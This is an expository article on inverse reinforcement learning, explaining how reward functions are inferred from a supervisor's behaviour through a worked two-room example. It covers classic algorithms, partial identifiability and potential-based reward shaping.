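# Inferring a reward function from a supervisor's actions: inverse reinforcement learning, its identifiability and its cooperative form

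## The problem of reading a reward function off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A system, called the learner, observes a person or agent, called the supervisor, and tries to infer the supervisor's reward function. This function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, according to how good it is for the supervisor.

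In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function, and a program searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In chess the reward is easy to write, since a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. For most tasks nobody has such a rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from Christiano and colleagues the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where the theory of reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward to write. People do perform these tasks, though, and IRL starts from their behaviour.

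Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) presented three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), the applications Russell had in mind included computational models of human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell named two uses: finding out which reward a natural system optimises, and apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's behaviour.

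Engineers had met the question much earlier. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a controller, a fixed rule that sets a machine's input from its current state, and tried to "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". A performance index is a cost to keep low, so it is a reward with the sign reversed. For linear systems with a single input and quadratic costs, he found that a stable controller is optimal for some such cost if and only if its return difference, a measure of its feedback, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Some controllers therefore fit no cost of this kind. Kalman also allowed for controllers that fit several, since he asked for all the indices.

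Economists came to this problem from revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. The early work dealt with single choices whose results are immediate. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand as a step towards choices that unfold over time. In 1987 Rust extended McFadden's statistical models of one-off choice to sequences of choices. This line of work is called dynamic discrete choice, and its mathematics is almost the same as that of IRL.

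### The two rooms

A building has a west room and an east room, and each room has two buttons. Button W always leads to the west room and button E to the east room, so pressing E in the east room means staying there. The supervisor presses one button at every step and never stops. The learner watches her for a very long time and finds that in each room she presses E 80% of the time and W 20% of the time. The discount factor is 0.5 and the entropy weight is 1 (both terms are explained below). The learner has to infer what she wants from this behaviour.

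The standard model for such a situation is a Markov decision process. Here, its states are the two rooms and its actions are the two buttons. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the supervisor takes action $a$ in state $s$. In this example, every such probability is 0 or 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, so here it has four values. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The supervisor's policy is to press E with probability 0.8 and W with probability 0.2 in either room.

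The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a supervisor who collects 1 at every step has 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in all. With $\gamma = 0.9$ she would have 10, and the distant future would weigh much more in her choices. The value function is this discounted total, as she can expect it from a given state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

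The action-value function is the same total when she takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The first term is the action's immediate reward, and the second is the value of what it leads to. A choice between two actions depends on their sums, and Cao and colleagues regard separating the two terms as the fundamental difficulty of IRL.

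### Optimal and softly optimal behaviour

An optimal supervisor takes, in every state, an action with the highest action value. She mixes two buttons only if they are exactly equally good for her, and in that case any other proportion would also be optimal. A learner that assumed strict optimality would therefore have to conclude from an 80:20 split that she is indifferent between W and E, even though steadily favouring one button suggests that she prefers it.

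Much of the literature therefore assumes a softly optimal supervisor, one who chooses better actions more often but not always. Formally, she maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is an entropy weight $\lambda$ times the entropy of her choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. Entropy is 0 for someone who always does the same thing and, with two buttons, reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for someone who tosses a fair coin. If $V$ now counts the bonus along with the reward, Cao and colleagues give the solution as

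$$V(s) = \lambda \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}$$

The formula on the right is the softmax, which gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0, the supervisor becomes strictly optimal, and as it grows, her choices become closer to uniformly random.

With $\lambda = 1$, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their action values. In both rooms the supervisor presses E with probability 0.8 and W with probability 0.2, a ratio of 4, so E's action value is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than W's. The 80:20 split maximises the sum of her expected action value and the bonus at each step. Compared with always pressing E, it lowers her expected action value by 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.28 and brings a bonus of 0.50, for a net gain of 0.22. A fair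 coin would lower her expected action value by 0.69 and bring a bonus of 0.69, which is no better than always pressing E.

The entropy bonus is odd if taken literally, and Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of her own choices. Economists derive the same softmax differently. They assume that each button's regular reward is raised or lowered by a passing whim that the supervisor feels but the observer cannot see, and that she always presses whichever button is best at that moment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts agree on the action values, the policy and the distribution of everything an observer could record, provided that the entropy weight is 1 and the whims are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale. An observer of the two rooms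 therefore does not need to choose between the accounts. On the economists' account, one time in five her whims favour W strongly enough to overcome a gap of 1.39.

### The inverse problem

Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains a supervisor's behaviour. The learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward function, along with either the supervisor's policy or recorded sequences of her states and actions. In the classical version, the learner knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and assumes that the supervisor behaves optimally for her reward function.

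Cao and colleagues separate the task into two parts. The first is statistical. The learner estimates the supervisor's policy by counting how often she takes each action in each state. If every state keeps recurring, these frequencies converge to the true probabilities. The learner can estimate any unknown transition probabilities in the same way. The second part is to infer the reward from the policy, which the learner would still have to do even if it knew the policy exactly.

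Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and is therefore always among the solutions, as Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Assuming soft optimality rules out this reward in the two rooms. A softly optimal supervisor with zero reward everywhere would press each button half the time, and this supervisor does not.

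### Why the reward and not just a copy of the policy

If the learner only had to behave as the supervisor does, in the same building, it could learn the supervisor's policy without inferring a reward function. This is usually called imitation learning or behavioural cloning. One advantage is that it does not assume the supervisor is pursuing a goal.

Inferring the supervisor's reward function, rather than only copying her policy, is useful when the environment changes. Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that button W now leads east and button E leads west. A copy of the old policy still presses E four times out of five, and now spends most of its time in the west room. The supervisor would switch to W if she had been pressing E to be in the east room, but would carry on as before if she just liked pressing E. Her old policy doesn't show which she would do, but someone who knows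 her reward function can predict it and act for her in the rewired building.

Economists call the general point the Lucas critique, after an argument Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules are their best response to the circumstances they face, so a change of government policy changes the rules, and a model that only summarises past behaviour will mislead when it is most needed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish drivers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the car market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.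 These computed results depend on the estimated preferences being right. Where a tax has varied a lot in the past, a plain statistical summary can predict some of the same effects with fewer assumptions, although it cannot show whether people are better off.

Machine learning researchers make the same argument about transfer. The Gradient quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to Arora and Doshi, Russell reasoned that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies and at most needs extending to new states. In an early success with a remote-controlled helicopter, researchers used recordings to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then taught the helicopter advanced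 manoeuvres using ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and planning routes with it improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. This is good evidence that the reward function is useful for planning trips, but weaker evidence that its parameters match travellers' preferences, because a reward function can produce good routes on today's roads and still misrepresent how people trade distance against hills or scenery.

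Sometimes people want only to know the reward and don't intend to act on it. Kang gives the example of a health economist who watches physicians choose treatments to learn how they weigh risk against benefit.

All of these uses except the simplest require more than a reward function that reproduces the supervisor's behaviour. Any reward function that yields her policy is enough to imitate her in the environment where she already acts, but Cao and colleagues stress that the learner may need her actual reward function to predict what she would do in a different environment.

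### Identifiable and partially identifiable rewards

Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if they produce the same data however much the learner collects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises this by treating a data source as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the learner observes $f(R^*)$, and with unlimited data it converges to some reward function $R$ for which $f(R) = f(R^*)$. All such $R$ are equally consistent with the data. They form the feasible set, which contains every reward function under which the assumed kind of supervisor would behave as observed.

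Strictly, a reward function is identifiable if unlimited data determine it, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it to a set of several reward functions. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in the two rooms adds $c/(1-0.5) = 2c$ to every action value. The differences between action values stay the same, so no choice changes and observing behaviour cannot reveal $c$. For this reason, a reward function is usually called identifiable if the data determine it up to changes like this one, which don't affect choices.

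More data of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity. After 100 presses in one of the rooms, the learner's estimate of the gap of 1.39 between the buttons has a standard error of about 0.25. After 10,000 presses the standard error is about 0.025, and it keeps shrinking as the record grows. But if two reward functions give the data the same distribution, Kang notes, no estimator that uses only those data can distinguish them. A different kind of data may do better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the ambiguity separately for several sources, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between whole sequences of events, so that a designer can take it into account when choosing between them.

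In the two rooms the learner knows the policy exactly, and what it knows comes to one equation for each room $s$:

$$r(s,\mathrm{E}) - r(s,\mathrm{W}) + 0.5\,\bigl[V(\text{east}) - V(\text{west})\bigr] = \ln 4$$

The supervisor may like being in the east room, or she may like pressing E and not care where it takes her. She may also like both, in proportions that differ from room to room. The learner has to infer four numbers from two frequencies.

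So far the supervisor has pressed her buttons as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version of the problem, the learner acts too, and both parties know that they share the supervisor's reward function, although at the start only she knows what it is. Suppose the learner will later take over the buttons in the two rooms. The supervisor then has a reason to choose her earlier presses partly for what the learner will conclude from them, even if they earn her less reward in the meantime, and the learner has a reason to interpret them with that in mind.

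## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations

A method for inferring a reward function from demonstrations has two parts. The first is a model of how the supervisor acts, which is used to determine what reward functions fit her recorded behaviour. Many usually fit, so the second part is a rule for choosing among them. Most of the ideas still used come from four methods published between 2000 and 2008, which give noticeably different answers in the two rooms.

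To keep the arithmetic short, suppose for now that the supervisor's reward depends only on the room she is in, and that the learner knows this. It then has to infer two numbers, $R(\text{west})$ and $R(\text{east})$, instead of four.

### The widest margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by assuming that the supervisor is strictly optimal and that the learner knows her whole policy. If such a supervisor presses E 80% of the time and W 20% of the time, she must be indifferent between them. The learner can therefore infer a preference only if it treats her presses of W as slips and takes her policy to be "always press E".

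It then needs a test for whether a given reward function makes this policy optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the test from the definition of optimality. Both buttons pay the same at the moment she presses them, because the reward depends only on the room. E is therefore optimal if the next state it leads to is worth at least as much, on average, as the next state any other action leads to. The values of the states follow from the reward. If $P_E$ is the table of transition probabilities under E, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, then $V = R + \gamma P_E V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R$. Putting this into the condition gives, for every other action $a$,

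$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

where the inequality must hold in every state. The rewards that satisfy it make up the feasible set.

In the two-room example, a supervisor who always presses E collects $R(\text{east})$ at every step once she is in the east room, so $V(\text{east}) = 2R(\text{east})$. From the west room, she collects $R(\text{west})$ once and then moves east, so $V(\text{west}) = R(\text{west}) + R(\text{east})$. The inequality therefore reduces to $R(\text{east}) \ge R(\text{west})$. Any reward function that satisfies this is feasible, including one that assigns 1,000 to the east room and 999 to the west, and one that assigns zero to both.

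To choose one member of this set, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. In each state they took the value of the next state under the observed action, subtracted the value of the next state under the best other action, and added up these margins. Since doubling every reward doubles every margin, there would be no largest total without a limit on the size of the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list this limit along with a second correction, a penalty on large rewards for designers who want most rewards to be zero. With $R_{\max}$ for the limit and $\kappa$ for the weight of the penalty, the problem is

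$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne E} \bigl[(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R\bigr](s) \;-\; \kappa \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the inequality above and $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly even with many unknowns.

In the two rooms each state contributes the same margin, $R(\text{east}) - R(\text{west})$, so the programme maximises

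$$2\,[R(\text{east}) - R(\text{west})] - \kappa\,[\,|R(\text{east})| + |R(\text{west})|\,]$$

Let $R_{\max}$ be 1. Raising $R(\text{east})$ above zero, or lowering $R(\text{west})$ below it, increases the margin by 2 and the penalty by $\kappa$ for each unit of change. The programme therefore sets the rewards to their limits, +1 for the east room and −1 for the west room, if $\kappa$ is less than 2, and sets both to zero if $\kappa$ is more than 2. The Gradient notes that a larger coefficient gives a simpler reward, and the simplest reward, zero everywhere, is useless because it fits any behaviour.

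Even with a light penalty, the size of the inferred rewards means little. The gap of 2 between the rooms comes from the limit of 1, which the designer chose. A supervisor who mildly prefers the east room and one who strongly prefers it will both always press E, so the programme returns the same rewards for both.

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small simulated problems, which Shaz-5's public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, describes and repeats. The first is a 5 by 5 grid that an agent crosses from the lower left to the upper right, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in a random direction. The repeated run recovered a reward close to the true one. In the second, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it does. The learner could represent the reward only with 26 overlapping bell-shaped functions of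 the car's position, and it found a reward with the right overall structure. The third replaces the grid with a continuous square in which each move covers a distance of 0.2 plus noise, and the solutions were "reasonable". The demonstrator in all three was a program with a known reward, so the experiments show that the method can work when its model of the supervisor is right, but they do not test it on people.

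People also rarely supply a complete policy. Arora and Doshi give the example of traffic data, which contain the paths cars took but not what each driver would have done in other situations. The third algorithm from 2000 uses recorded paths like these and estimates the values of policies by averaging over sampled runs. The slides from Brown University call it "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

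### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought a policy that performs as well as the supervisor under the true reward, without trying to recover that reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the learner knows the features $\phi$ but not the weights $w$. In driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one and which lane it is in.

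The method works with a policy's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy can expect to collect:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the weights have length at most 1, then for the supervisor's policy $\pi_E$ and the learner's policy $\tilde\pi$

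$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E) \rVert$$

If a learner's feature expectations are within 0.1 of the supervisor's, its value is therefore within 0.1 of hers for every reward of this form, including the true one, which the learner does not have to identify.

The algorithm builds such a policy in rounds, starting with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the supervisor beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then adds the policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when no weights give her more than a small margin.

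In the two-room example, there is one feature for being in each room, and every run starts in the west room. The supervisor's feature expectations are 1.2 for west and 0.8 for east. Suppose the algorithm begins with "always press W", whose feature expectations are 2 and 0. The weights that give the supervisor the largest advantage over this policy are negative for west and positive for east. The best policy for those weights is "always press E", whose feature expectations are 1 and 1. The supervisor's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, four fifths of the way towards the second, so she can't score higher than both under any weights, and the algorithm stops. To match her exactly, the learner picks a policy at random at the start, "always press E" with probability 0.8 and "always press W" with probability 0.2, and keeps to it.

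This learner behaves very differently from the supervisor, who keeps changing rooms. The difference doesn't lower the reward if only the rooms matter to her. But if she enjoys walking between the rooms and gets a reward of 1 for each walk, her expected discounted total from walking is 1.12 and the learner's is only 0.80, because the features don't include walking. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows at most in proportion to the part of the reward that the features don't capture. They also point out that having a separate feature for every state-action pair captures the whole reward, although the learner then has many more quantities to estimate.

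Their guarantee comes with a number of demonstrations. With $k$ features, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the supervisor's value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it sees

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

independent recordings. The number of states does not appear in the formula, which matters for problems with millions of them. In the two rooms, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability would take about 7,000 recordings. This is a worst-case figure, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in practice.

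Their first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. The learner approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more demonstrations. Two other programs learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region and never reached the expert's level, because the best action can differ between cells in the same region.

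In the second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The learned policy collided about as often as he did, in 13% of time steps against his 12%, but it spent 32% of its time in the middle lane against his 47%. The inferred weight on collisions was positive for this style and negative for the "nice" one. It was also slightly positive for a style in which the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, though he was supposed to be indifferent to collisions. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They also chose the final policy for each style by inspecting the candidates, and they could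 not measure how well the policies performed on the true reward because nobody had specified one for any style.

### Maximum entropy

Both earlier methods have trouble with a supervisor who is not perfectly consistent. If no reward makes her behaviour clearly better than every alternative, searching for the widest margin won't find a good one. Feature matching still works, but very different policies can match the same features, as in the example of the two rooms, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one.

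Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a reason. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the supervisor's average feature counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy. It adds no preference between paths beyond what the feature counts require. If every action has a certain outcome, this distribution has the form

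$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature counts, $\theta$ the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely.

Over two presses, starting in the west room and without discounting, the supervisor arrives in the east room 1.6 times on average. Both distributions in the table have this average.

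| Presses | Arrivals in the east room | Pick one button and stick to it | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, E | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| E, W | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| W, E | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| W, W | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A supervisor who presses E with probability 0.8 each time, independently, would produce the maximum entropy column. The other column requires her second press to repeat her first, and the feature counts provide no evidence that it does.

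The learner finds the weights by making the observed paths as probable as possible. The slope of the log-likelihood, which shows the direction in which to change the weights, is simply

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

the observed feature counts minus those expected under the present weights. In the example, a weight of 0 on arriving in the east room makes all four paths equally likely and gives 1 expected arrival. The observed figure is 0.6 higher, so the learner raises the weight. At a weight of 1 it expects 1.46 arrivals, which is still too few. At ln 4 ≈ 1.39 it expects exactly 1.6 and stops.

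Even in the two rooms, there are more than a million possible paths after 20 presses, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with two passes. The backward pass starts at the end and, for each state, adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue. These sums give the probability of each action. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how often the supervisor is expected to visit each state. If actions have uncertain outcomes, their formula is an approximation that assumes chance has a limited effect on behaviour. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version from 2010, doesn't need this assumption. It models a supervisor who can't know how chance events will turn out before she acts, and this is the softly optimal supervisor described earlier.

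For the original problem, with endless presses and a discount factor of 0.5, the softly optimal model determines the difference in reward between the rooms. Her 80:20 split between E and W implies that E's action value is ln 4 higher than W's. The next room's reward arrives one step later and therefore counts half, so $R(\text{east}) - R(\text{west}) = 2\ln 4 \approx 2.77$. Unlike the widest-margin method, this one uses the split to measure how strong her preference is. The result depends on the assumed entropy weight, and a weight of 2 instead of 1 would give a difference of 5.55 from the same presses.

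Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recording 12 weeks of driving that covered more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network by over 300,000 segments and described each trip by 22 feature counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They dropped about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and tried to predict the routes of the others from their starting points and destinations.

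The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, and in 53.0% of trips it matched at least 90% of the distance. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72.4% and 43.1%, a margin-based method gave 75.3% and 46.6%, and a turn-by-turn model, which models each turn separately, gave 77.7% and 50.8%. The differences were statistically significant, but the lead over the turn-by-turn model was small. The maximum entropy model was better at assigning probabilities, giving a typical recorded trip almost three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did. This is useful for a program that has to estimate where a driver is heading.

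### A probability for every reward

The rival model came from Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir had introduced in 2007. Here the learner does not pick a single reward function. It starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate before seeing any behaviour, and updates these probabilities after each observed action:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_t \frac{e^{Q^*_R(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*_R(s_t,a')}}$$

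$Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the action value under reward $R$ if the supervisor acts optimally from the next step on. The product is the likelihood, the probability that a supervisor with this reward would have taken the observed actions.

Suppose the learner considers only two rewards for the two rooms and gives each a prior probability of one half. The first assigns 2.77 to the east room and 0 to the west room, so the supervisor presses E with probability 0.8. The second assigns 0 to both rooms, so she presses each button half the time. If her first press is E, the probability of the first reward rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. If the next press is W, it falls to 0.39, because W is more likely under the second reward. After ten presses, eight of them E, the likelihoods of the sequence under the two rewards are 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0010, and the first reward has a probability of 0.87.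 After a hundred presses in the same proportion, it is practically certain.

If the reward can depend on actions as well as rooms, a third candidate is possible, under which the rooms are worth nothing but pressing E is worth 1.39 wherever she is. This reward also makes her press E with probability 0.8, so every press changes the probabilities of the first and third candidates by the same factor. If the two start out equally likely, they stay equally likely however many presses the learner observes. The Bayesian method's output shows this ambiguity, whereas the widest-margin programme would return one answer without a warning. But the relative probabilities of the two rewards come entirely from the prior, so a lopsided prior would leave the learner confident in one over the other without support from the demonstrations. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the learner has to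 compute the optimal action values for every candidate it considers.

Ziebart and colleagues raised a different objection, about the likelihood. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road leads straight to B and the other soon splits in two. The Bayesian model gives each road a probability of one half, because the best route along either is equally good. The direct route therefore gets one half and the other two get one quarter each, although the driver has no reason to prefer the direct one. The maximum entropy model gives each route one third. On the return trip, the Bayesian model can give the same three routes different probabilities, because the driver reaches the junctions in a different order. In the two rooms, the models give the same result because both rooms offer the same two buttons.

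### How much data the learner needs

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns the learner's performance. More recent work studies how fast the inferred behaviour and the inferred reward converge as the number $n$ of demonstrations grows.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) compare IRL with behavioural cloning in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier guarantees for IRL were weaker than those for cloning, even though an IRL learner also knows how the environment works. The excess error, the part that better data would remove, shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making it ten times smaller took a hundred times as many recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it shrinks like $1/n$ for softly optimal supervisors and rewards that are weighted sums of features, so ten times as many recordings are enough. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures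 how far one probability distribution is from another, applied here to whole trajectories. The recordings do not have to cover every state evenly. The guarantee also holds if no reward in the class explains the supervisor exactly, in which case the learner approaches the best available approximation.

They prove the same rate for the squared error in the reward weights, and show that under deterministic transitions, if the model is right, no method can do much better. However, their measure scales each error in the weights by how strongly it affects behaviour. In the two rooms, an error in the difference between the rooms' rewards counts, but an error that adds the same amount to both counts as zero. The theorem therefore guarantees fast learning only for the aspects of the reward that affect behaviour.

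Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this problem by fixing a convention. Their learner first estimates the supervisor's policy, then selects one of the rewards compatible with it, using a least-squares rule that gives more weight to situations she is often in. Because the selected reward is unique, an estimate's error can be measured against it, and they prove bounds on that error for a finite amount of data. Their data come from one long recording in which each observation depends on the one before, which fits the learner in the two rooms better than the usual assumption of many independent recordings. But the estimate converges to the reward the convention selects, which may not be the supervisor's actual reward. They acknowledge that the convention does not remove the ambiguity.

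### Current applications

Travel is still one of the main applications. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews work on how people choose routes and plan their days. It finds the best support for planning on large road networks, rewards that vary with context, inference from incomplete trip records, and generating daily schedules. There is much less evidence from real interventions or from moving a learned reward to another road network, the uses in which a reward should be better than a copy of behaviour. A flexible reward function can also absorb whatever else affects the data. If a bridge was closed during recording and the learner doesn't know it, drivers will seem to dislike the bridge. Congestion causes a similar problem, because a toll that moves some drivers to another road also changes travel times for everyone else. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend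 stating which routes were open and adding a traffic model before using an inferred reward to predict the effect of a toll.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give language model alignment as an example of a task where good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to reward. They also prove that fitting a policy $p$ by maximum likelihood, the usual method of making the demonstrated text as probable as possible, is equivalent to a form of maximum causal entropy IRL in which the candidate rewards are $\lambda \ln p(a \mid s)$. A language model trained on examples of good answers can therefore be regarded as already having an inferred reward, the log-probability of each word given the text before it. IRL can add something only if the designer restricts the candidate rewards differently, for example to weighted sums of a few features.

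In the two-room example, this reward is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for pressing E and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for pressing W, whichever room the supervisor is in. It reproduces her behaviour exactly. But using this reward means assuming that she likes button E and does not care about the room, so it predicts that she will keep pressing E after the electrician crosses the wires.

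## Why different reward functions can explain the same behaviour

The log-probability reward is one of many reward functions that reproduce the supervisor's behaviour in the two rooms. Adding ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to each of its values gives reward A, which is 1.39 when she presses E and 0 when she presses W, whichever room she is in. Reward B is 2.77 for every step she begins in the east room and 0 for every other step, whichever button she presses. She presses E 80% of the time under both rewards, even though reward A means she likes pressing E and reward B means she likes being in the east room.

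Under reward A, the buttons differ only in the 1.39 that E gives immediately. Under reward B, pressing E gives her 2.77 one step later, which is discounted by half, so E is again ahead by 1.39. In both cases, later rewards don't favour either button, because each button works the same way from both rooms.

As the Bayesian example showed, more data can't separate these two explanations. To see what remains unknown, suppose the learner has unlimited data and knows the supervisor's planner, the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour, including how often she makes mistakes. In practice the learner rarely knows the planner, which adds further ambiguity.

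### Changes of reward that do not change behaviour

The simplest such change is to add the same amount to every reward. This leaves her choices unchanged only because she never stops. If a third button ended the process, an extra 10 per step would give her a reason not to press it.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what a strictly optimal supervisor does, since the best action stays the best, but it does change how often a softly optimal supervisor chooses each action. Doubling reward A raises E's advantage to 2.77, and she then presses E 94% of the time. A learner can therefore recover the scale of her rewards, but only if her entropy weight is known.

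Another change that behaviour doesn't reveal comes from the practice of giving a program extra rewards to help it learn faster. Suppose a designer wants a program to stay in the east room and gives it reward B, plus a bonus of 5 for every walk from west to east. A strictly optimal program will then keep going back to the west room in order to earn the bonus again. Staying in the east room is worth 5.55 in all, and shuttling between the rooms is worth 7.03 from the same starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

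$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it again. Over a whole run everything cancels except the first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The change in her total reward depends only on her starting state, which she can't influence, so the ranking of the ways she could continue stays the same. A constant bonus is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

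Potential shaping also turns reward B into reward A, using a potential of 2.77 for the east room and 0 for the west room. In the west room, pressing E now gives a reward of 0.5 × 2.77 ≈ 1.39, and pressing W gives 0. In the east room, shaping subtracts 2.77 from the reward for every press, which cancels the room's original reward, and adds 1.39 for pressing E. Reward A therefore gives, at the button press, the discounted value of the reward that B gives one step later.

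*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive rescaling or potential shaping may lead to a policy that is suboptimal for the original reward. According to *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes, the original proof needs a condition on the transition probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result under weaker conditions in 2022.

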